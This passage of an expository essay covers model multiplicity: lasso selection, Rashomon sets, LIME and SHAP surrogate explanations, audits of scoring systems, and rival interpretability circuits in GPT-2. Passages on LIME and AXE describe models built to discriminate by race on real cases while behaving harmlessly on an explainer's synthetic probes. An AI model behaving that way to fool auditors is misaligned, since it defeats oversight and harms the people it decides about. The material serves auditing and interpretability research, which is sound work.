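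The last objection is that decision-makers need one model. Battey and colleagues agree that one well-fitting model is usually enough for prediction. Hoeltgebaum and Battey add that a model of the real causes is likely to give more stable predictions when conditions change. The near-copies x₁ and x₂ from the lasso example show why. Fitted alone, x₁ has a coefficient of 5.00 and x₂ has one of 4.96. For a person with a value of 0.1 on both, both models predict about 0.50. For someone with 0.1 on x₁ and −0.1 on x₂, the first model predicts 0.50 and the second about −0.50. A forecaster can use either model until people like the second person appear, but needs to know about both models to know to watch for them.

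The choice matters more when the decision is to change one of the variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were two proteins and a doctor had a drug that lowered only x₁. The drug would work if x₁ caused the disease and fail if x₂ did. If the lasso selected only x₁, the drug would look like the obvious choice. The set would show that the doctor cannot determine from the data which protein causes the disease, and so whether the drug would work. The doctor might then prefer a treatment that lowers both proteins, or ask for a trial first. In other cases, the same action may be best under every model in the set, and the decision-maker can take it without knowing which model is true.

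People can act on one model and still publish the others. Battey and Cox recommend that researchers who publish summaries of a set also publish the full list of models. A hospital could then use one model for its daily predictions, while a researcher planning the next study could see which other models the hospital had not ruled out.

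## Regressing a system's outputs on its inputs

A bank's scoring model takes named inputs, such as income, existing debt and the number of open accounts, and returns a score. An auditor who can run the model can fit a small regression with the score as the response and the inputs as explanatory variables. This regression is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one to explain it. The problem resembles the one Cox and Battey studied, because the auditor chooses variables from a fixed list. But a bank's model usually returns the same score for the same input, and the auditor can generate as many observations as the budget allows.

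### How LIME builds a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one decision at a time, so its surrogate only has to match the system for inputs similar to the one in question. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. LIME represents the text as a list of its words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if removed.
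2. It makes several thousand altered copies, typically 5,000, by removing words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It follows the lasso path until K words have entered, then fits weighted least squares to those K words alone. The K coefficients are the explanation.

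For images, LIME removes patches of similar pixels instead of words. Ideally, it would find the K words whose fit has the smallest weighted squared error, but searching all the subsets would take too long, so it uses the lasso instead. The final least squares fit undoes the shrinkage of the coefficients, but it cannot change which words the lasso selected.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. A single LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

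In real posts, words from the same message header tend to appear together, like the near-duplicate variables that make lasso selections misleading in medical data. LIME separates these words by removing words at random from copies of a post. Under the 2016 paper's sampling scheme, any two words have a correlation of about one third across the copies before weighting, however often they occur together in real text. The drawback is that LIME has to run the classifier on texts that nobody would write.

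### Explanations that change from run to run

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but later researchers have often found it unstable. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Each run makes new random copies, so an input can have a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in another. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues list stability among five main problems. They point out that someone who sees the explanation change cannot tell whether the method or the model is responsible.

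Explanations of a deterministic system can be unstable because a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the system's curves and interactions. The surrogate's error varies from one random set of copies to the next and acts like noise. If two words have nearly equal effects and only one can be among the K selected, the choice between them depends on which copies were drawn.

Using more copies reduces this kind of instability, and with enough of them every run would give nearly the same answer. But that answer would still depend on the kernel width, on what replaces a removed part, and on K. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the kernel width is hard to choose when there are many inputs, and that LIME's usual sampling ignores the dependence between inputs.

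Some researchers repeat the method and compare the results. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports running LIME 20 times for each patient. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs, which equals 1 if every run ranks the image regions identically. High consistency does not show that an explanation is faithful, since all the runs share the same settings. An analyst can get a perfect score by using the same random seed for every run.

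Different surrogate explanations of a prediction can be equally good, so the objection in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) that "only one can be the true rationale" is too strict for surrogates. Suppose a system's score is the plain average of ten unrelated inputs with equal variance. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and each set of three accounts for 30% of the variation in the score. LIME with K = 3 could select a different set on every run. All 120 sets are equally good summaries, and none is the true rationale, which involves all ten inputs.

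### What a test does when queries are cheap

A confidence set of surrogates would contain every small subset of inputs that a test does not reject when comparing it with a surrogate that uses all the inputs. In the medical examples, errors in the response limited what the test could detect. Here the response has no error, so the limit comes from the full surrogate's misfit, which is the part of the output that surrogate cannot reproduce. The misfit depends on the inputs, so the F-test is no longer exact, but an analyst can correct for this with thousands of randomly chosen queries. The larger problem is that the auditor chooses the number of queries.

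The noncentrality, which measures how much signal a subset misses, grows in proportion to that number:

δ = number of queries × (signal variance lost per query / misfit variance).

Suppose a bank's scores run from 0 to 100 and the full surrogate has a typical error of 10 points, a misfit variance of 100. A smaller surrogate omits one input, and the signal it loses has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, a variance of 0.1. The ratio is 0.001. Omitting the input raises the typical error from 10 points to 10.005, which would matter to nobody. The table shows how often a 1% test would reject the smaller surrogate:

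| Queries | Noncentrality | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

Most complex systems use nearly every input at least slightly, so they have no true sparse surrogate. More queries therefore remove one surrogate after another from the confidence set until it is empty. In a medical study, by contrast, more data remove the false models and leave the true one. An empty set can be informative in genetics, where a short explanation might have existed, but for a neural network it only confirms that no regression on a few inputs matches the network exactly.

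Whoever sets the number of queries can therefore largely decide the result. A company that wants its three-input explanation to pass can test it on a few hundred queries, and a critic who wants it to fail can use a million.

An auditor can show that a deterministic system uses an input without a significance test. If changing only the number of open accounts changes the score, the system uses that number. One such pair of queries is enough, but no number of unchanged scores proves that the system ignores the input. For a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, the auditor can repeat each query and average the results. The auditor still has to find out how much an input matters, and that requires knowing whether a surrogate is faithful enough rather than whether a test rejects it.

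### Choosing a margin

A tolerance set contains all the models in a chosen class whose loss is within a chosen margin of a benchmark. Many researchers call it a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Breiman had used the film's name for near-ties between models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set as

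R(ε) = {models f in the class F for which expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε},

where f_ref is a reference model and ε is the margin. The reference can be the best model in the class or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is. Nobody knows the expected loss exactly, so analysts estimate it by the average loss on the data.

For surrogates, F could be all linear regressions on at most three inputs, with squared error as the loss and the full surrogate as the reference. If the auditor allows a 1% increase in squared error, the surrogate from the table belongs in the set, because its squared error is 0.1% higher. About 1,000 queries are enough to show this, since the estimated increase would be 0.1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. A million queries would make the estimate more precise, but the surrogate would stay in the set.

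A test with a 1% level rejects a true model in at most 1% of repeated samples, and an analyst can choose that level without knowing anything about banking. The margin of a tolerance set, by contrast, is the amount of extra error that is acceptable for a given purpose. An analyst cannot derive this margin from statistical theory, and a company has an incentive to choose a large one.

Published margins vary a good deal. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used a margin of 5% for models that predict a car's next action from a driving scene. This admitted all 100 tree-based models, which were within 2% of one another, but only 32 of the 116 neural networks. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) used 15% for models of house prices and admitted 16 of the 85. The count stayed at 16 for margins from about 10% upwards, so the exact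 choice made little difference in that case.

A small margin doesn't guarantee a good explanation if the reference is poor. In the example with ten equal inputs, all 120 three-input surrogates tie for best, and each leaves 70% of the variation unexplained. If the reference is the best of them, the tolerance set contains all 120 at any margin. If the reference is the full surrogate, which is exact in this case, the set is empty at any reasonable margin, which preserves the warning that an empty confidence set gives. Readers also need to know how well each surrogate fits in absolute terms, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that LIME's users see an estimate of this next to the explanation.

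### Listing every model within the margin

With a few dozen inputs, an analyst can fit a linear surrogate to every small subset of them and keep the subsets that fall within the margin. Each of these subsets gives infinitely many acceptable models, because its coefficients can change slightly without exceeding the margin. With squared error, the acceptable coefficients fill an ellipsoid around the least squares solution, so a list of subsets with one ellipsoid each describes the whole set of acceptable models. The same geometry applies to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, if the analyst builds each curve from a fixed set of steps.

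Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easier to list because there are finitely many of a given size. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method by Arslan and colleagues that lists sparse trees from best to worst. The analyst can stop at the first tree outside the margin and know that the list is complete. The method requires yes-or-no inputs, so the analyst must first turn a quantity such as income into questions like "above 30,000?".

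No comparable list exists for neural networks. Researchers instead sample the tolerance set by training many networks and keeping the good ones. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks at a time, varying one source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks within the margin than varying the data order, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. The number of models in a tolerance set therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they differ.

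### The range of an input's importance

Fisher and colleagues summarize a tolerance set by how much its models depend on each input. They measure a model's reliance on an input by scrambling that input, so that it carries no information about the response, and comparing the losses:

reliance = expected loss with the input scrambled / expected loss without scrambling.

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The smallest and largest values across the tolerance set form a range, which Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance. If the low end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input. If the high end is close to 1, none relies on it much.

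A small example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and a system's output equals x₁ plus a misfit with variance 1. A model that predicts with x₁ alone has an expected squared error of 1, which rises to 3 when x₁ is scrambled, so its reliance on x₁ is 3. A model that predicts with x₂ alone has an error of 1.02 and a reliance on x₁ of 1. With a margin of 0.02, both models are in the set. The model 2x₁ − x₂ is also in the set, with an error of 1.02 and a reliance on x₁ of about 8.8. The range for x₁ therefore runs from 1 to 8.8, although few people would propose the equation that gives the upper end.

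An auditor who can run the system can vary x₁ and x₂ independently. The model with x₂ alone then has an error of 3 and is excluded, and the range for x₁ narrows to about 2.7 to 3.2.

### The disagreement with Breiman

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against the traditional statistical practice of assuming that a particular kind of model generated the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) summarizes Breiman's argument that if many different models fit equally well, nobody can determine which one generated the data. Breiman preferred to treat the mechanism as unknown and use algorithmic models more.

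Battey and colleagues write that Breiman used the effect to challenge the relevance of statistical models, "a view that we do not share". Cox replied to Breiman in 2001 that his critique rested "in part on a caricature", but one with enough truth in it to be thought-provoking. Both sides accept that several models often fit almost equally well, but Battey and colleagues still aim to find the true one.

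Battey and colleagues' position is reasonable for a disease that may have only a few causes. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because we already know that no three-input regression produced its outputs, and coverage has no meaning without a true sparse model. Someone who agrees with them about genetics can still prefer a tolerance set for surrogates. An exception is a system that really is sparse, such as a scorecard that adds up points for five inputs. That system has a true model, which an auditor with query access can usually identify.

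### Many surrogates or many systems

The surrogates in a tolerance set all describe the same system, and all of them can be accurate. If the set instead contains scoring models trained on the same loan records, each model is a different system and may treat the same applicant differently. If the bank uses one of these models, an explanation of another does not explain the bank's decision, however accurate both models are.

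An outsider who cannot run a system usually collects records of its inputs and outputs, trains a second model to imitate it, and explains the imitation. That explanation is easy to mistake for an explanation of the system. Several imitations may reproduce the records equally well and still respond differently to inputs outside them.

Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They fitted a broad class of flexible models to the published scores and calculated the least and the most that a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. They didn't need to assume that COMPAS belonged to their class, only that some model in the class imitated it well and relied on race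 and sex to the same degree. This assumption is weaker than the one needed to trust a single imitation, but an outsider still cannot check it.

### Five imitations of Amazon's recommender

In 2021, journalists at the news site The Markup investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. They could not run Amazon's system, so they collected pairs of products that had appeared first and second in searches and trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict which came first. They explained the forest's predictions with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The most important input was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by the number of reviews.

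Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the analysis with five imitations. Their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.72, but they used the inputs quite differently. The table shows the share of each imitation's total importance that went to four of its seven inputs:

| Imitation | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Sold by Amazon | Reviews | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, The Markup's settings | 0.69 | 0.853 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
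| Random forest, default settings | 0.69 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.246 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.650 | 0.177 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | 0.72 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 0.69 | 0.587 | 0.245 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The most accurate imitation used the lasso penalty and only one input, so a reader who saw it alone would not learn that other inputs might matter. The default forest gave a column of random numbers almost as much weight as the brand. Some of the differences arise because the shares for forests and regressions are calculated differently. The forest calculation also tends to favour inputs with many distinct values, such as random numbers. But the SHAP explanations, which use one measure for all five, also differed.

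Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company can contest such an audit by blaming the choice of imitation. The table supports this conclusion for second place, which goes to reviews in both forests and to "sold by Amazon" in two of the regressions. It does not support the conclusion for the main finding, because the brand comes first in all five imitations. Reporting all five would therefore have strengthened The Markup's main finding and warned readers that the rest of the ranking may depend on the imitation. Five is still a small sample, and a company would search deliberately for an accurate imitation that ignores the brand. The low end of Fisher and colleagues' range would show whether a given class contains one.

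Rawal and colleagues propose to do without imitations. Their method fits one additive model to the recorded outputs while hiding a random selection of inputs at each step, so that the model learns to make a rough prediction from whatever inputs are available:

output ≈ F(G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the available inputs j).

G is the starting point when nothing is known, F converts the total into a probability, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of input j for that case. On the Amazon data, the method usually ranks the brand first and often ranks "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues present the second result as new, although two of their imitations had given the same order.

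The method returns a single answer because, under mild conditions, its objective has only one minimum. As with the lasso, other answers may fit almost as well. The additive model is also a surrogate, even if its authors don't count it as an imitation. It credits an input for predicting the output while other inputs are hidden, so "sold by Amazon" may get some of its importance from indicating that a product is an Amazon brand. Rawal and colleagues say they make no causal claims. Their result shows that the input helps predict Amazon's ranking, but not that the ranking would change if a different company sold the product.

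### Whether explanations can tell equally accurate models apart

A good explanation method should give equally accurate models different explanations if, and only if, the models work differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb tested this on their 16 house-price models and on 27 models of wine quality. LIME almost always ranked the same input as most important for every model. SHAP ranked different inputs first in 10% to 12% of comparisons between two models. For those pairs, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top-ranked input than the other model was. The check failed for 66% to 76% of the pairs, about as often as it would with random explanations. They suggest that many of the differences came from SHAP and not from the models. LIME's agreement is also hard to interpret, because one input may dominate in all the models or LIME may be missing real differences.

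Someone can deliberately deceive LIME by building a model that decides by race for real people but switches to a harmless input for the artificial cases that LIME generates. *Rule of Thumb* reports experiments with five such models, in which LIME ranked the protected input (race or gender) first in at most 0.3% of cases.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes AXE, a score that avoids artificial cases. For each decision, AXE takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those inputs alone, and predicts the decision from the decisions in those cases. The score is the share of decisions predicted correctly across the data set.

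In tests on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP, AXE always scored an explanation naming the protected input higher than one naming the harmless input. For a credit model designed to fool LIME, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. Two older measures, which alter inputs and record how much the output changes, ranked the two explanations in the wrong order in half of their tests. The task was fairly easy for AXE because each model based its decisions on the protected input alone, so people with the same value of that input nearly always received the same decision.

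AXE uses only the recorded inputs, the recorded outputs and the explanation. It therefore gives any explanation the same score for two models with the same outputs on the data, even if one model uses x₁ and the other uses its near-copy x₂. For the same reason, when a model uses only x₁, an explanation that names x₂ scores almost as well as one that names x₁. To tell which feature the model uses, an auditor has to run it on cases where x₁ and x₂ differ. Such cases are rare in real data, so the auditor would have to construct them, and a deceptive model can behave differently on constructed cases.

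## Many circuits for one behaviour

An auditor who has a model's weights, and not only its inputs and outputs, can look for the parts of the model that produce an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often report a circuit, a small part of the network that they think produces one behaviour. Finding a circuit is a subset-selection problem, and several very different circuits can pass the same test.

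### Components and connections as candidates

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on each word position separately. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its own output to it:

new total = old total + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

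A connection runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still study because of its size, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Counting the separate inputs of each head, it has about 32,500 connections. Researchers choose a circuit from these connections, or from the components themselves, much as an analyst chooses variables for a regression:

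| Regression | Network |
|---|---|
| Explanatory variable | Component or connection |
| Subset of variables | Circuit |
| Leaving a variable out | Ablation |
| Fit to the response | Faithfulness to the full network's behaviour |
| Encompassing model | Full network |

Ablation can mean replacing a component's activity with zero, with an average or with its value on another input. The choice matters because some components produce nearly the same output whatever the input, and later components depend on that output. Setting it to zero can hurt the network's performance even if the output carries no information about the current input.

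Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The correct name here is Mary, and the network gives the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of all other heads with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Before scores are converted into probabilities, the correct name's score exceeded the repeated name's by an average of 3.56 in the full network, and the circuit's average lead was within 0.46 of that.

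A smaller circuit, which left out two kinds of head, came within 0.1 of the full network. Faithfulness alone would not have led Wang and colleagues to the larger circuit they published. They preferred it because the smaller one differed more clearly from the full network when they ablated further heads in both.

### A discovery method that resembles the lasso

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, but several methods now automate the search. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mostly use one called DiscoGP, which works as follows:

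1. DiscoGP gives every connection e an adjustable number, lₑ. The connection's chance of being in the circuit is σ(lₑ), where σ(l) = 1/(1 + exp(−l)).
2. It draws a random circuit using these chances and sets the signal along every other connection to zero. The network's weights do not change.
3. It measures how badly the circuit does on example sentences. It also runs the rest of the network without the circuit, which should fail if the circuit contains what the task needs.
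4. It adds a penalty for size and adjusts every lₑ slightly to lower the total.
5. After many repetitions, the connections that still have a high chance of being included form the circuit.

The total that DiscoGP minimizes is

misfit + λ₁ × (average of σ(lₑ) over all connections) + λ₂ × (success of the rest of the network).

The second term works like the lasso's penalty, and a larger λ₁ removes more connections. The output is again a single selection, which does not show how close the alternatives came. Unlike the lasso, DiscoGP does not shrink the connections it keeps, because it penalizes the expected share of connections kept, not their strength.

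DiscoGP's result also depends on chance, whereas the lasso almost always has exactly one solution. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP twice on the name task with different random numbers. Both circuits produced the right name every time, but they shared only 18.5% of their combined connections.

### Every explanation of a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a behaviour has only one explanation under the field's own criteria. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. A single network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logical operation to each neuron, and each circuit had about 536 interpretations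 on average, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could carry out its steps. They found 159 perfect matches. In larger networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and part of a network that classifies handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

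*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested whether training small networks to be sparse would give them a unique circuit, using methods that included a lasso-type penalty on the weights. Sparsity was only weakly associated with having a unique circuit, while larger hidden layers clearly increased the number of equivalent circuits.

These counts come from networks that nobody would need to audit. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a neuron that contributes nothing to computing XOR, just as many models in a confidence set differ only by a noise variable.

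### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small by adding another penalty to DiscoGP. After a first run has produced a circuit, the second run pays for every connection it reuses:

extra penalty = λ₃ × (sum of σ(lₑ) over the first circuit's connections) / (number of all connections).

On the name task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. Both chose the right name in every test sentence. Of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, 96 (4.1%) were in both, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and computer code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

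The two name circuits look more alike at the level of components. Of the components that appear in at least one of the circuits, 64% appear in both. But each circuit includes about 70% of all components, so even two random sets of that size would overlap by more than half. The circuits differ mainly in how information travels between components.

The accuracy test was also lenient. A circuit passes if it scores the right name above the wrong one, even if its other predictions are nothing like GPT-2's, and guessing would pass half the time. Chen and colleagues used a different discovery method to compare this criterion with a stricter one, which requires the circuit to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under the original criterion and 34% under the stricter one.

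They then found 20 circuits for the name task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. The circuits used 7,382 connections in total, and only 11 were in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections alone scored over 90%. The 20 circuits therefore overlap substantially in the connections that matter most for accuracy. Chen and colleagues also write in an appendix that some of the extra connections may be noise.

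### Three connections that suffice

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared connections for the smallest group that still worked and found a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first layer's MLP, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. With every other connection set to zero, the chain chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences.

This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the score of whatever name it attends to, which is usually the right one. A likely explanation is that the chain gives the head no information about which words to attend to, so it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head lowers John's score more, and Mary ends up with the higher score. If that is right, the chain reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that has little to do with the algorithm Wang and colleagues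 described.

Removing any one of the three connections from the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have judged all three unimportant.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found one after they split the task by the order of the names, so they conclude that even these three are not essential. But the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore answer correctly using position alone, without identifying which name is repeated.

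### Backup components

Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in the same network. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that these backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

Wang and colleagues show why backups are a problem for explanations by describing a network with two identical parallel circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit but an incomplete explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full network should have similar effects. Their own circuit met this requirement for heads chosen at random,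 but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the circuit and the full network differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads cannot explain their results, because these take over only after damage, whereas their circuits are all active in normal operation. But they score a circuit after setting more than 95% of the network's connections to zero. This is itself severe damage, so their measurements do not establish that the circuits are all active in normal operation.

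When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two name circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. In Wang and colleagues' example, by contrast, removing one circuit leaves the other working. Chen and colleagues' second circuit works alone but could not replace the first, so either both depend on some of the 96 connections they share, or the rest of the network interferes with the second when the first is missing. Either way, GPT-2 does not contain two complete and independent mechanisms for the task.

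### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the network's scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Suppose a researcher records D scores and treats two values as equal if they fall in the same interval of width δ. If no connection changes a score by more than B, circuits with s connections can produce at most about

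(2sB/δ + 1)^D

distinguishable results. If there are more circuits of that size than results, at least two circuits must give the same result. With a large enough surplus, two of them must also have few connections in common. Small differences between their scores do not change the answer as long as the network prefers it by a wide enough margin.

The argument guarantees a match only when few scores are recorded, because the number of possible results grows exponentially with the number of scores while the number of circuits stays the same. The proof uses a simplified network with one removable connection for each head and MLP, which for GPT-2 small gives 156 connections and fewer than 10⁴⁷ subsets. If each score can take 100 distinguishable values, 24 scores allow 10⁴⁸ results, and a match is no longer guaranteed. A match would also show only that two circuits agree with each other, and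 both could be equally bad. Chen and colleagues have to assume separately that the circuits stay close to the full network, and their main theorem assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists. The evidence for rival circuits therefore comes from the experiments.

### Testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to the exhaustive testing behind a confidence set of models. It follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to change the answer and whether removing different ones would also work. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could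 test them all.

The questions had two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz recorded the neurons' activity while the model answered the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") and copied it into the full question. If the model then scored Simba above Scar, the answer had flipped. Yavuz chose 12 neurons separately for each question in each of three small models. The table shows how many answers flipped, and for how many of those two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

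| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two separate subsets | Size of smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with an original lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead.

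This pattern can arise simply because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, which gives 792 smallest subsets, and many pairs of these subsets have no neuron in common. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons to flip the answer, and any two groups of nine out of 12 share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the group looks much more replaceable when the lead is 2.

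Yavuz's controls show that having a larger effect than random neurons is not enough to establish that selected neurons carry the relevant information. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. In the two-step questions, copying activity from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the lead, so much of the effect there may come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

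This was a small exploratory study. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, and identified the separate subsets from scores without checking what the models would write. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz did check the model's output for four subsets. All four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons.

Choosing 12 neurons is also a kind of reduction. It favours neurons with strong individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination, as Cox reduction missed gene 1852. A subset that can change an answer also may not be able to produce one. Yavuz's results show that different subsets of neurons can push a model from Scar to Simba, but not that different subsets can each compute the answer Scar.

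### Different circuits with the same computation

Circuits can also differ in structure while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and a mixed sample. They used three datasets for each of these five conditions and repeated this for five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

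A method called ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the network's predictions by less than a threshold. The result depends on the order of the tests, because each removal affects the next measurement. Chen and colleagues found that merely renumbering the heads within each layer gave different circuits for the name task. The circuits had 353 connections on average, and 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

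Makou and colleagues' circuits varied just as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet the circuits did about equally well on one another's data. Connections that ACDC selected for only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In models above 70 million parameters, swapping internal activity between frequency ranges also barely affected copying.

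For those models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The connections selected in all five recovered only 14% to 71% across all the models, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Connections that can replace each other drop out of the strict intersection, as near-copies did with Bach's bootstrapped lasso. Chen and colleagues' count of 11 connections common to 20 circuits has the same weakness, and counting the connections found in most of the circuits might have revealed a larger core.

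Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on one another's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A second set of 75 Pythia circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", again had a shared core that recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

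These results do not refute Chen and colleagues. Makou and colleagues chose a task that needs only one mechanism and did not use an overlap penalty to make their circuits differ. They show that structural differences are poor evidence of different mechanisms, but they did not test whether Chen and colleagues' two name circuits work in the same way. Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.

### What to count as one explanation

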